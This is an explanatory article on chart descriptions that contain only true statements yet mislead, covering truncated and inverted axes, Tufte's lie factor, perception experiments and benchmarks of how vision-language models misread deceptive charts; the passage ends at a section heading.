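# Accurate but misleading AI descriptions of charts and data visualizations

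## How a chart description can be true and still mislead

An accurate but misleading chart description contains only true statements but leaves the reader with a false belief about the data or the chart itself. This usually happens because the writer has omitted a fact that the reader needs to interpret those statements correctly. For example, a caption can describe the overall trend correctly but omit that the chart's scale starts at an unusual number. Human caption writers have always been able to mislead in this way, but the problem now extends to AI because people increasingly use AI models to describe charts, both for readers in a hurry and for blind readers.

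A chart turns numbers into visible marks by a fixed rule, called its visual encoding. A bar chart shows each number as the length of a bar, a scatter plot shows numbers as the position of a dot, and other charts use color or size. The value axis, usually the vertical one, is the scale that lets a reader turn a length back into a number. If it starts at zero, a bar twice as long stands for a number twice as large. If it starts higher, or if the designer has cut a section out of it, the lengths are no longer proportional to the numbers, and differences look larger than they are. This is called a truncated axis. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "misleaders" for flaws that distort the data behind a chart, and truncated axes are among the most common. Researchers have documented more than 70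 types of misleader in real charts, and the types that Tonglet and colleagues tested include cherry-picked data as well as misleading ways of drawing it.

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that turns on-screen content into speech or braille. To convey an image, it needs alt text, a written substitute that the publisher attaches to the image. Zong, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rich Screen Reader Experiences for Accessible Data Visualization* that because alt text is fixed, blind readers have to accept its author's interpretation of the data. For charts, W3C, the web's standards body, advises publishers in *Complex Images* to pair a short alt text with a longer description that covers scales and values as well as trends.

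A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text; many papers call it a multimodal large language model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. People use these models to summarize charts, answer questions about them and make them accessible (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026, *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*). Here, "chart description" means any of the resulting text, whether it is a caption, a chatbot's answer or alt text.

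### Four levels of content

Two descriptions of the same chart can both be correct and have almost nothing in common. Researchers often compare descriptions using a scheme from *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (Lundgard and Satyanarayan, 2021). Lundgard and Satyanarayan asked 120 people to describe charts drawn from a set of 50, then sorted the 2,147 sentences they wrote into four levels by the kind of information each one carried. The examples below paraphrase descriptions of one of their charts, which shows the share prices of large technology companies from 2000 to 2010.

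| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | How the chart is built: type, title, encoding, axis ranges and scales | "The vertical axis shows price, from 0 to 800." |
| L2 | Statistics and comparisons between data points | "Google has the highest price and Microsoft the lowest." |
| L3 | Visible trends and patterns | "Prices fluctuate but rise overall, with an extreme drop in 2008–2009." |
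| L4 | Context from outside the chart | "The financial crisis caused the drop." |

Facts about axes belong to L1. Lundgard and Satyanarayan give a template for L1 sentences with slots for the lowest and highest value on each axis, so a program that knew how the chart was built could state the axis value that reveals the distortion without understanding the data. They also separate L1 and L2, which don't require anyone to look at the chart, from L3, which does. This difference matters for misleading charts because a writer can compute an L2 sentence from the data table, which the axis doesn't affect, while an L3 sentence usually comes from looking at the chart and can repeat its distortions.

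L1 nonetheless has a poor reputation. *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for chart descriptions, treats narrating axis labels as a fault because it repeats what the reader can already see, though it makes an exception for visual details that support a larger point. The objection is reasonable for an ordinary axis and a sighted reader. It has little force for someone who cannot see the chart, and a sighted reader may also overlook an axis that starts at an unusual value.

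### Home sales on a truncated axis

Tonglet and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bar charts, which they credit to 2020 work by Claire Lauer and Shaun O'Brien. Both charts show home sales of 15,509 in 2015 and 16,303 in 2016. In one, the vertical axis starts at zero, and the bars are nearly the same height. In the other, it starts at 15,000, so each bar shows only the sales above 15,000.

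| | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | 15,509 | 16,303 | +5.1% |
| Height of bar, in homes above 15,000 | 509 | 1,303 | +156% |

The second bar on the truncated chart is 2.56 times as tall as the first, though sales rose by only about 5%. Nothing on the chart is false, and a reader who checks the axis labels can work out the true figures.

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on graphics, proposed a measure for this sort of distortion in 1983. His lie factor, as datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor* reproduces it, is a ratio:

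lie factor = size of the effect in the graphic ÷ size of the effect in the data

Tufte's lie factor is the percentage change shown in a graphic divided by the percentage change in the data, so a faithful graphic scores 1. His example was a newspaper graphic of American fuel-economy standards, which were to rise from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon, or 53%. The lines representing the standards grew by 783%, which gives a lie factor of 14.8. The home-sales chart has a lie factor of about 30 (156% ÷ 5.12%).

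If *a* is the first value, *b* the second and *c* the start of the axis, the bars grow by (*b* − *a*)/(*a* − *c*) and the data by (*b* − *a*)/*a*. Dividing the bars' growth by the data's gives a lie factor of *a*/(*a* − *c*), which here is 15,509/509, or about 30. The 2016 figure, *b*, cancels out, so the lie factor would be the same whether sales grew by 1% or 50%. It depends on how close the start of the axis is to the first value. An axis that began at 10,000 would give a lie factor of 2.8, and one that began at 15,500 would give more than 1,700.

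On Tufte's own website, Lebedev (2001) argued in *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages* that the Lie Factor should divide the growth ratios instead of the percentage changes. If data go from 1 to 1.01 and the graphic goes from 1 to 2, Tufte's formula gives 100 and Lebedev's gives 1.98. By Lebedev's method, the home-sales chart scores 2.56 ÷ 1.051, or about 2.4. Another reader replied that Tufte had defined "size of effect" as percentage change and was entitled to his definition. That seems right, but Tufte's larger number for the home-sales chart means that the growth looks thirty times as large as it was, not that the second bar is thirty times too tall.

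A high lie factor alone also doesn't show that a chart misleads. Nightingale's *The Lie Factor and the Baseline Paradox* gives the example of a line chart of global temperature with a lie factor of around 110. When a commentator redrew the chart with an axis starting at zero, the warming almost disappeared. Tufte himself advised against starting a time series at zero when this hides changes in the data. A common way to reconcile this advice with the lie factor is to require a zero baseline only for bars, because they are filled down to their base and so suggest that it is zero, while lines don't. The article questions whether the distinction is that clear. Still, it covers the home-sales chart, which has bars, and it means that an automatic warning about every axis that doesn't start at zero would raise many false alarms.

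### Four ways to describe the same bars

Suppose that someone asks a vision-language model to describe the truncated chart. Each of these answers is possible:

- "Home sales increased from 2015 to 2016."
- "Home sales rose sharply from 2015 to 2016."
- "Home sales rose 5.1%, from 15,509 in 2015 to 16,303 in 2016."
- "Home sales rose 5.1%, from 15,509 in 2015 to 16,303 in 2016. The vertical axis starts at 15,000, so the 2016 bar is about two and a half times as tall as the 2015 bar."

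"Home sales increased" gives only the headline. It states a direction but no size, so a sighted reader will take the size from the bars, which suggest that sales more than doubled. Checking the axis labels would correct this, but people who rely on a caption often won't check. A screen-reader user learns only that sales rose by some amount, so they are probably misled less, though they might reasonably assume that nobody would chart a small rise.

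The phrase "rose sharply" repeats the chart's distortion. "Sharply" fits the bars but doesn't fit the data very well. Still, the word is hard to call false, because no agreed threshold separates a sharp rise from a mild one, and after several flat years 5.1% might even count as sharp. For a sighted reader, the text and the picture agree, so each appears to confirm the other. A screen-reader user is worse off, because they get the exaggeration without the axis labels that could expose it.

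The plain "rose 5.1%" is a silent correction, meaning that it gives the right numbers without any hint that the chart's design distorts them. A sighted reader sees an accurate figure beside a picture that conflicts with it. Some readers will notice the conflict and look at the axis. Others will keep the impression they got from the bars, and experiments on truncated charts show that this impression can be strong. A screen-reader user will understand the change in the housing market but not how the chart looks, because anyone told of a 5.1% rise will imagine two bars of almost equal height.

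The last answer adds disclosure, so both readers can now form correct beliefs about the sales and the drawing. Disclosure has two parts, the misleader and its effect. "The vertical axis starts at 15,000" would be a true L1 sentence, but it leaves out the effect. A listener who knew how bar charts work could subtract 15,000 from each figure and compare the remainders, but few will do that while a screen reader is talking. W3C's guidance allows for describing the effect, since it includes the relative heights of columns among the things a long description may need. Disclosure also doesn't accuse the designer of deception. Designers truncate axes out of habit or carelessness as well as on purpose, and the reason is rarely clear from the image alone.

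### Errors of fact are a different problem

If the model had written "home sales more than doubled," it would have misread the chart. The same bars could prompt either that sentence or "rose sharply," but the claim of doubling is false, as anyone can check from the two sales figures. Mahbub and colleagues report a real misreading. They inverted the vertical axis on a line chart of data with a moderate upward trend. When asked about the overall trend, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "moderate decrease."

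Models also make things up. In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) had ChatGPT and Claude describe a chart about wage theft, then had a fresh session redraw the chart from the description, and repeated the cycle. The original chart credited its data to "FBI, EPF," a typo for EPI, the Economic Policy Institute. When the researchers later asked for a description for a blind person, both models named the source as the "Economic Policy Foundation," which had nothing to do with the data.

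Checking a description against the data or the source can, at least in principle, reveal what a model misread or invented. The same check would show that "increased" and "rose 5.1%" are accurate, but it wouldn't clearly settle whether "rose sharply" is. A model that never misread or invented anything could therefore still produce misleading descriptions.

### When the right number is not enough

Silent correction has several advantages. For a person who wants to know what happened to home sales, "5.1%" is more useful than a vaguer answer. It is also short, which matters to someone listening to alt text. Silent correction can also result from a sensible method. In one technique that Tonglet and colleagues tested, a model copies the chart's numbers into a table, and a second model answers questions from the table alone. Because the table leaves out the axis, a truncated axis can't distort the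 second model's answer, but the second model can't mention it either.

But people also read charts to judge whoever published them. Suppose the home-sales chart comes from a real-estate agency that wants buyers to hurry. A sighted reader who notices the axis may trust the agency less and look harder at its next chart. The correction removes this evidence about the agency, so a blind reader who hears only "rose 5.1%" might trust the agency more, because the claim sounds modest and precise.

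People also use a description to discuss the chart with others who have seen it. Suppose a colleague in a meeting mentions the huge jump in 2016. A screen-reader user who knows that the rise was 5.1% disagrees, and neither can tell why the other is so sure. One sentence about the axis would explain the disagreement. Without it, the screen-reader user may seem to have misunderstood despite having the right figure, and has no picture to point to in reply. The same omission would make it harder for a blind editor to decide whether the chart was fit to publish.

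A silent correction may also be wrong. In Elavsky and Bearfield's sessions, both models immediately replaced "EPF" with "EPI" without mentioning it. The replacement happened to be right, but Elavsky and Bearfield observe that the data might really have come from a body called EPF, and that a reader might have wanted to know about the typing error anyway. A model that reads sales figures off a chart with a truncated axis can likewise get one of them wrong. A listener who gets only the percentage does not know there is anything to check. If the description also includes the axis and the heights of the bars, the listener can compare them with the percentage or ask a sighted person to check them.

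## How chart designs distort what people see

Cutting off an axis is only one way to distort accurate data. In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (2015), Pandey, Rall and colleagues grouped misleading designs by the kind of mistake they cause. Some exaggerate or understate a difference, and others reverse the message, so that a rise looks like a fall. A vague sentence such as "sales increased" is still true when the chart exaggerates the increase, but a writer who trusts a reversed chart will report that sales fell, which is an ordinary factual error.

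### Axes and scales

*Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs* (Rho, Rau and colleagues, 2024) cites a collection of 1,143 charts that people had labeled as misleading. The most common problem was the choice of axis, at about 29%.

A truncated axis, like the one on the home-sales chart, makes differences look larger than they are. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart of tax rates on which one bar is six times as tall as the other, though the rate it shows is only 1.13 times as high. To prevent this misreading, a description has to state where the axis starts and how the heights of the bars compare with the values. If the designer cut a stretch out of the middle of the axis, the description has to give both ends of the gap.

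An inverted axis puts the high values at the bottom. Reuters used one in a 2014 chart of gun murders in Florida. Murders rose sharply after the state's 2005 "stand your ground" law, but the line goes down, so a hasty reader concludes that they fell. Bergstrom and West, in *Calling Bullshit*, think most readers would work this out with a little time, but people scrolling through a news feed often only glance at a chart. A description of this chart needs to mention that values increase downward and that murders rose.

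A dual-axis chart plots two sets of numbers against separate scales, one on the left and one on the right, so its designer can stretch or shift either line. Suppose sales rise from 100 to 110 on an axis that covers only that range, while costs rise from 100 to 150 on an axis from 0 to 500. The sales line climbs the full height of the chart, while the cost line climbs a tenth of it. Readers will think sales grew faster, when costs actually grew five times as fast. Any point where the lines cross is also meaningless, because changing either scale would move it. A description should match each line to its axis, give both ranges and compare the percentage changes.

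A chart's shape also affects how steep a trend looks. A line that runs from corner to corner of a square chart rises at 45 degrees. If the chart is half as wide but the same height, the line rises at 63 degrees, and if it is twice as wide, at 27. The labels stay the same, but readers may mistake a gradual change for a rapid one, or the reverse. This distortion is hard to disclose because no single shape is correct. A description is most useful if it states how much the values changed and over what period, perhaps with a note that the chart is unusually tall or wide.

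On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the steps from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are the same length. The scale suits data that grow by multiplication, but a quantity that doubles every year appears as a straight line, and someone who assumes an ordinary scale will badly underestimate its growth. The description has to say that the scale is logarithmic and what each step multiplies by. A time axis that gives unequal intervals the same spacing causes a similar mistake. If a chart places 1990, 2000, 2010, 2011 and 2012 at equal distances, a quantity that grew by the same amount every year will seem to stall after 2010. The description has to say that some gaps represent ten years and others one.

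### Size, depth and color

Bubble charts show numbers as circles. The area of a circle is π*r*², so doubling the radius quadruples the area. Suppose a designer draws the value 10 with a radius of 1 cm and the value 20 with a radius of 2 cm. The areas are 3.1 and 12.6 square centimeters, and a reader who compares them will think the second value is four times the first. To double the area, the designer should make the second radius √2 cm, or about 1.41 cm.

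The area here grows by 300% and the data by 100%, which gives a lie factor of 3. If the second value is *k* times the first, the lie factor is (*k*² − 1)/(*k* − 1), or *k* + 1, so the exaggeration grows with the ratio between the values. On a truncated bar chart, the lie factor depends only on the first value and the start of the axis. To correct the impression, a description has to give the true ratio and explain that the designer scaled the circles by radius.

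Three-dimensional drawing distorts sizes through perspective. Mahbub and colleagues explain that in a tilted pie chart, the slices at the front look larger than they should and those at the back look smaller. Readers can misjudge the slices' order as well as their sizes. Giving the percentages makes the correct order clear, but only mentioning the tilt explains why a sighted colleague might remember a different slice as the largest.

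Maps that shade each region by its value depend on the reader's sense of which colors mean "more." Mahbub and colleagues' examples include maps with colors that are too similar, rainbow scales, and colors in no sensible order. A designer can also reverse the usual scale, so that readers mistake the regions with the lowest values for those with the highest. A description should explain which colors stand for high and low values and name the regions with the highest and lowest values.

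### Which designs mislead people most

Pandey and colleagues tested four designs: a truncated axis, an inverted axis, a stretched line chart and bubbles with misleading areas. Each of their 330 online participants answered a question about one chart, shown in either a faithful or a distorted version. The distorted versions led to major misreadings. Ezera (2016) calls the effects "rather large" in *Study Asks, How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, an article for the charting company Infogram.

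Rho and colleagues later compared 14 designs. For each design, they made four pairs of charts, with the same data and question in both charts of a pair. They analyzed the answers of 68 American undergraduates, who saw all 112 charts and were told to work quickly, as if scrolling through social media. The students spent an average of about 13 seconds on each chart. The table shows the share of correct answers for nine of the designs.

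| Design | Faithful version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Line chart, uneven time axis | 95.2% | 8.0% |
| Line chart, dual axes | 80.8% | 16.1% |
| Line chart, inverted axis | 97.0% | 16.5% |
| Pie chart, 3D | 74.6% | 21.3% |
| Scatter plot, logarithmic axis | 98.1% | 36.7% |
| Bar chart, 3D | 89.9% | 52.2% |
| Line chart, truncated axis | 87.8% | 59.1% |
| Bar chart, truncated axis | 86.7% | 61.0% |
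| Map, inverted color scale | 97.7% | 84.9% |

Rho and colleagues suggest that people rely heavily on the convention that values increase upward and to the right at regular intervals, so they are misled most when a designer breaks it. The exact ranking of designs may not be reliable, because the type of question varied with the design. For pie charts, for instance, students had to order every slice correctly, and many failed even with a flat pie.

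Rho and colleagues' conclusion that truncated axes have a negligible effect is harder to accept. Truncation lowered accuracy on bar charts from 86.7% to 61.0%. They report an odds ratio of 1.4 for truncated bars, below their cutoff of 1.68 for a small effect, but 1.4 is roughly the ratio of the two accuracies. The odds of a correct answer were about 6.5 to 1 on the faithful bars and 1.6 to 1 on the truncated ones. That makes the odds ratio about 4, a medium effect on their scale, though smaller than the effect of inversion.

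### Accurate text beside a misleading chart

Charts usually appear with text, but people can misread a distorted chart even when that text is accurate. In *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations*, O'Brien (2017) showed 256 people charts of home sales in Phoenix, Americans without health insurance, and full-time employment. Half saw faithful charts and half saw distorted versions. Both groups read the same accurate paragraphs about the data, but the people who saw the distorted charts still misinterpreted the information. Of these experiments, O'Brien's comes closest to testing silent correction on sighted readers, because the paragraphs gave the right information without warning about the distortion.

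*How People Are Influenced by Deceptive Tactics in Everyday Charts and Graphs* (Lauer and O'Brien, 2020) reports a larger experiment that randomly assigned 329 people to one of four treatments and showed each person one bar, one line, one pie and one bubble chart. The distorted designs caused people to misread all four chart types. Neither exaggerated titles nor earlier coursework in data visualization affected people's answers.

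Titles may affect where people look. Lauer and Sanchez (2023), in *What Eye Tracking Can Show Us About How People Are Influenced*, recorded the eye movements of 57 people and found that they spent significantly less time looking at the axes when a line chart had an exaggerated title. A caption such as "sales rose sharply" could plausibly also draw attention away from the axes, where a sighted reader could check the claim.

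In *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues tested four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated vertical axes, and all four helped to some extent. The most effective was showing people an accurate version of the chart, which a written description cannot do.

### Knowing the numbers but keeping the impression

O'Brien's participants might have ignored the accurate paragraphs, or they might have understood them and still felt that the differences were large. The best evidence that the second explanation is possible comes from experiments by Correll and colleagues, who asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how different two values were or how quickly values were changing. The values were shown on simple charts with a vertical axis that started at 0, 25 or 50% and went up to 100%.

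In Correll and colleagues' first experiment, 40 people each rated the size of the change shown in 48 bar and line charts. The higher the axis started, the larger they rated the change (p < 0.0001). Moving the start from 0 to 25% raised the average rating by 0.36 points. Almost everyone got the direction of the change right, so they had understood the charts. Ratings did not differ significantly between bar and line charts (p = 0.50), although many guidelines treat truncating the axis as a fault only in bar charts.

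The second experiment tested whether a visible warning helps. Thirty-two people rated ordinary truncated bars, bars with a break near the bottom, and bars that faded out at the base to suggest they continued below the chart. Neither warning reliably reduced the exaggeration. The overall comparison was borderline (p = 0.05), so a larger study might find a small effect, but designers can't count on a broken axis to correct the exaggeration.

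In their third experiment, Correll and colleagues had 25 people type in the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. If the exaggeration came from ignoring the axis labels, typing in the values should have removed it. People estimated the change about equally well at every level of truncation (p = 0.96), but they rated it as larger when the axis started higher (p = 0.003). More than half later mentioned the manipulated axis without being asked. Someone can apparently read that a value went from 60% to 72%, notice that the axis is cut off, and still feel that the increase was big.

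This result matters more for chart descriptions than any other in this section, because if people keep the exaggerated impression after working out the numbers themselves, a caption that supplies the same numbers may not remove it either. But the samples were small, and participants read the values from the chart instead of from text. The charts also had no real subject, so participants couldn't tell whether a change of 12 points was important, and no rating was strictly wrong. O'Brien's study, which used accurate text and realistic topics, supports the same conclusion, and the two studies together are more convincing than either alone.

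Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports that 83.5% of participants across five studies perceived differences as larger on truncated charts. The effect persisted after they had learned about truncation, and people with better graph-reading skills were not less susceptible. This suggests that disclosure may also help only modestly. A sentence about the axis gives sighted readers grounds to distrust the bars, but the bars may still look dramatic.

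However, exaggerated impressions do not always lead to wrong answers. In *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, Long and Kay (2024) asked 122 people questions with definite answers about a company's monthly profits in two years. Truncating the axis had little effect on how well they judged differences in units. It had more effect on their judgments of percentage growth, because an axis that starts high enough can change which of two months appears to have grown faster.

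Suppose April profits rose from 60 to 84, or 40%, and May profits from 40 to 52, or 30%:

| Start of axis | Growth of April bar | Growth of May bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 48% | 40% |
| 20 | 60% | 60% |
| 30 | 80% | 120% |

An axis that starts at 10 exaggerates both increases, but April's percentage growth still looks larger. If the axis starts above 20, May's looks larger. In Long and Kay's experiment, truncation that reversed the order in this way reduced the share of correct comparisons of percentage growth by about 12.5 percentage points (95% interval: 5.5 to 19.5). Milder truncation did not measurably reduce accuracy. A description of such a chart should therefore state which month grew faster in percentage terms, because readers are likely to get this backward.

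### Does an axis have to start at zero?

Experts disagree about whether truncating an axis is deceptive. Darrell Huff, who wrote *How to Lie with Statistics* in 1954, thought every chart of positive values should start at zero. Bergstrom and West, like the journalist Alberto Cairo, apply the rule to bar charts but not to line charts, which show values by position instead of length. Chad Skelton, another writer on charts, argues that most line charts should start at zero too, unless zero is arbitrary or a small change is important.

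In experiments by Correll and colleagues, truncating the axis exaggerated how large changes looked in both bar and line charts, which counts against a sharp distinction between the two. Correll and colleagues still reject Huff's rule, because how large a change should look depends on what it means to the reader, not on the data alone.

A rise in body temperature from 37°C to 40°C takes a patient from normal to a high fever. On a Celsius axis that starts at zero, the rise is only 8% and looks like a slight slope. The same rise is 5.5% in Fahrenheit (98.6 to 104 degrees) and about 1% in Kelvin. A chart with any of these zero-based axes would score a perfect 1 on Tufte's lie factor, yet all three would hide what a doctor needs to see. Zero is a natural point of comparison for home sales but not for body temperature, because zero degrees has no bearing on whether someone is ill. Correll and colleagues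 list other charts that work better without a zero baseline, including stock charts, where small movements can mean large gains or losses.

One alternative is to choose the axis range according to how much the data normally vary. Witt tested this in five experiments with 9 to 20 people each. She set the range in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out data are, so that small effects would look small and large effects large. Correll and colleagues report that people made the fewest errors judging effect sizes when the axis covered about 1.5 standard deviations. The rule is sensible for researchers with a full dataset, but someone who has only an image of two bars usually can't apply it. Long and Kay are more cautious about charts for general audiences, and advise against a fixed truncated axis when designers don't know what questions readers will ask.

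For these reasons, an AI describing a chart should not treat every truncated axis as a fault. On a fever chart, it can safely state that the axis runs from 36°C to 41°C, but adding that the chart exaggerates the rise would be a mistake, because it could persuade someone that a dangerous fever was trivial. If the axis started at zero, "The patient's temperature stayed fairly flat" would match the line, but the AI would need to add that the temperature rose three degrees, from normal to a high fever, which is hard to see at that scale.

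## How misleading designs change what models report

People can keep an exaggerated impression of a truncated chart even after typing in its values. A vision-language model might avoid this by copying the values from the labels without comparing the bars. It might also make mistakes that few people would. The result depends on how the model gets from the image to its answer.

### Labels, positions and shapes

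The safest method is to read printed values. If the home-sales chart has its figures printed above the bars, a model can copy them and calculate the rise no matter where the axis starts.

Many charts don't print values, so the model has to estimate them from the axis. If the home-sales axis runs from 15,000 to 16,500 and the 2015 bar reaches 34% of the way up, the bar's value is 15,000 + 0.34 × 1,500, or about 15,510. A model that assumed the axis started at zero would get 0.34 × 16,500, or about 5,600. A model can make a similar error with a logarithmic scale. The point halfway between 10 and 100 stands for √(10 × 100), or about 32, but a model that assumed a linear scale would report 55.

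A model can also describe a chart by its overall shape, reporting "an increase" when a line slopes upward and "double" when one bar is twice as tall as another. This works on most ordinary charts, but it is the method most vulnerable to misleading designs.

| Design | Printed values | Estimates from the axis | Overall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated axis | Reliable | Wrong if the model assumes a zero baseline | Exaggerates differences |
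| Inverted axis | Reliable | Wrong if the model assumes that values increase upward | Reverses the trend |
| Dual axes | Reliable | Wrong if the model uses the other line's axis | Invites comparison of unrelated slopes |
| Logarithmic axis | Reliable | Wrong between labels if the model assumes an ordinary scale | Understates growth |
| Unusually wide or tall chart | Reliable | Reliable | Flattens or steepens the trend |
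| Bars not drawn to scale | Reliable | Wrong | Wrong |

A model's answer alone rarely shows which method it used, but a record of its steps can give a hint. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a city's largest source of water. Groundwater had the tallest bar but was labeled 29.8%, while the shorter bar for surface water was labeled 41.2%. The model wrote that it would trust the printed numbers, then selected groundwater because its bar was tallest. One step later it compared the percentages, switched to surface water and submitted the right answer. Li and colleagues caution that the text a model writes may not reveal the reasoning behind its actions, but the selections themselves show that a model can read the labels correctly and still choose by bar height.

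Models may answer some questions from prior knowledge rather than from the chart. Tonglet and colleagues found that models answered 34.7% of questions correctly on misleading real-world charts, compared with 24% and 22% on two sets of charts with invented data. They suspect that the models had prior knowledge of some of the real events. A description based on such knowledge could be correct even if the model misread the chart, but the model would have no prior knowledge of a company's unpublished sales figures.

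### Where errors arise inside a model

In many vision-language models, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, an adapter converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) investigates which of these parts causes errors. Its test, FUGU (Fundamentals of Graph Understanding), has 3,968 questions about 768 simple scatter plots. Each plot has 1 to 16 colored shapes at whole-number positions, and the questions ask for counts, coordinates, distances, extremes and averages.

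One study tested three fairly small open models: Llama 3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. All three counted a single point correctly every time and failed every time with 16 points. When Llama had to list the coordinates of every point, its accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded.

To find out whether the encoder had lost the positions, Tartaglini and colleagues trained linear probes, simple programs for recovering a fact from a model's internal numbers. The probes recovered the coordinates from all three vision encoders with 100% accuracy, but they were less accurate inside the language models. Accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never reached the encoder's level in Llama, but stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which was also the best at listing coordinates. Giving Llama and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates as text substantially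 improved their answers. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in passing information from vision to language. The evidence is good but indirect, because a probe can recover information that the model never uses.

Supplying the correct coordinates did not always help. It made all three models worse at answering questions about correlations, clusters, outliers and the type of curve that fit the data on plots of 16 to 128 points. A model may therefore be better at judging an overall pattern from the picture than from a list of numbers, even though a misleading design distorts the picture.

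The FUGU results suggest how an inverted axis could cause a model to misreport a trend even when its encoder works perfectly, although none of the FUGU plots was misleading and larger models may behave differently. The language model has to combine the position of the line with the order of the numbers on the axis to report the trend correctly. If it receives the slope clearly but fails to connect it to the axis, it will report a fall when the data rose.

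### Measuring the effect of a misleader

Models make mistakes on ordinary charts too, so a wrong answer on a misleading chart doesn't show that the design caused it. Mahbub and colleagues address this with VisDeception, a benchmark of paired charts that show the same data, once faithfully and once with a single misleading feature. The data come from ChartQA, a widely used set of questions about real-world charts. The benchmark covers eight categories of misleading feature with 100 pairs each, or 800 pairs in all. The figure sometimes appears in the paper as 1,600 pairs, but that is the number of individual charts.

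The questions don't hint that anything might be wrong. For a truncated bar chart, the model rates the difference between two bars on an ordered scale of seven options. For a line chart with an inverted axis, it rates the overall trend from "strong decrease" (option 1) to "strong increase" (option 7). A program works out the correct option from the data table, so both charts in a pair have the same correct answer.

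Mahbub and colleagues then calculate a Deception Score:

Deception Score = (1/*N*) × Σ (|*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*|)

*G* is the correct option, *O* is the model's answer on the original, faithful chart, and *M* is its answer on the misleading one. Each of the two terms is the number of steps between an answer and the correct option. Subtracting the error on the faithful chart leaves the error that the misleading design added, and the score is the average over all *N* pairs.

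One example compares the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool, which differ by about 15%. The correct answer is option 3. If a model chooses 4 on the faithful chart and 6 on the truncated one, its errors are one step and three steps, so the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2. Judging the model only on the misleading chart would attribute all three steps to the truncated axis, although the model was already one step off on the faithful chart.

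A score of zero doesn't always mean the model read the chart well. If the model in this example had chosen 2 on the truncated chart, it would have been one step off in both cases, and the pair would have contributed nothing even though the answer changed. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel out across pairs. A model that gave the same answer to every chart would score zero too. This may have happened with Qwen3-VL 2B, the smallest model tested, which scored exactly 0 on truncated and dual-axis charts. The paper reports no statistical test for either, probably because the model's answers never changed.

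### Results by misleader

Mahbub and colleagues report results for ten models, and the table shows four of them. Higher scores mean the misleading design added more error, and negative scores mean the model was slightly more accurate on the misleading charts.

| Misleader | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 2.11 |
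| Unsuitable chart type | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.80 |
| Sizes out of proportion to data | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Misleading map colors | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Truncated axis | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Dual axes | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| 3D pie or donut | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Stretched or squeezed chart | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| All pairs | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

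The other six were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B, Pixtral 12B and three smaller versions of Qwen3-VL. The Claude model is Haiku 4.5 in the paper's tables but Haiku 3.5 in one passage, which makes it harder to use the result to judge a particular generation of Claude. The list of models tested also includes three versions of InternVL that have no results, and leaves out the 32B version of Qwen3-VL.

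Inverted axes distorted the models' answers by far the most, accounting for about half of GPT-4o's overall score and about two-thirds of Claude's. The trend options are symmetric around "no clear trend," so a model that mistakes a slight increase for a slight decrease is two steps off. Reversing a moderate trend adds four steps, and reversing a strong one adds six. Assuming complete reversals were the only added errors, GPT-4o's score of 1.97 would mean it reversed about half the trends if all were moderate, or about a third if all were strong. Reporting a rising line as a "moderate decrease," as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, was therefore unusual for Gemini but routine for most of the other models.

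Unsuitable chart types include bar charts of continuous data and line charts that connect unrelated categories, such as countries, and so suggest a trend where there can't be one. These charts hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.02) but had a large effect on Qwen3-VL 32B (1.80). The 8B and 32B versions of Qwen had higher overall scores than the 2B and 4B versions, so the larger versions were not reliably safer.

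Truncated axes moved GPT-4o's answers by less than half a step and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost nothing. A plausible reason is that the program derived the correct option from the percentage difference, so a model could read two values, compute the difference and ignore the height of the bars. A model that can do this could write "rose 5.1%" under the home-sales chart, but the result doesn't show which adjective it would choose when writing freely.

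An earlier version of the project gave different results for charts with distorted proportions. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted a model as misled if its answers changed significantly between the two versions of a chart. Answers changed significantly for all ten models when axes were inverted, for nine when charts were stretched or squeezed, and for seven when axes were truncated. In the later study, stretching and squeezing significantly changed the answers of only one model. The choice of models explains some of this difference, but the design may explain more. The later study stretched half of these charts and squeezed the other half. If stretching raised a model's ratings and squeezing lowered them, the two shifts would partly cancel out in a test for movement in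 one direction. The 2025 study also couldn't show whether a changed answer was worse, a problem the Deception Score was designed to fix.

### Rating a rise as "a little" or "a lot"

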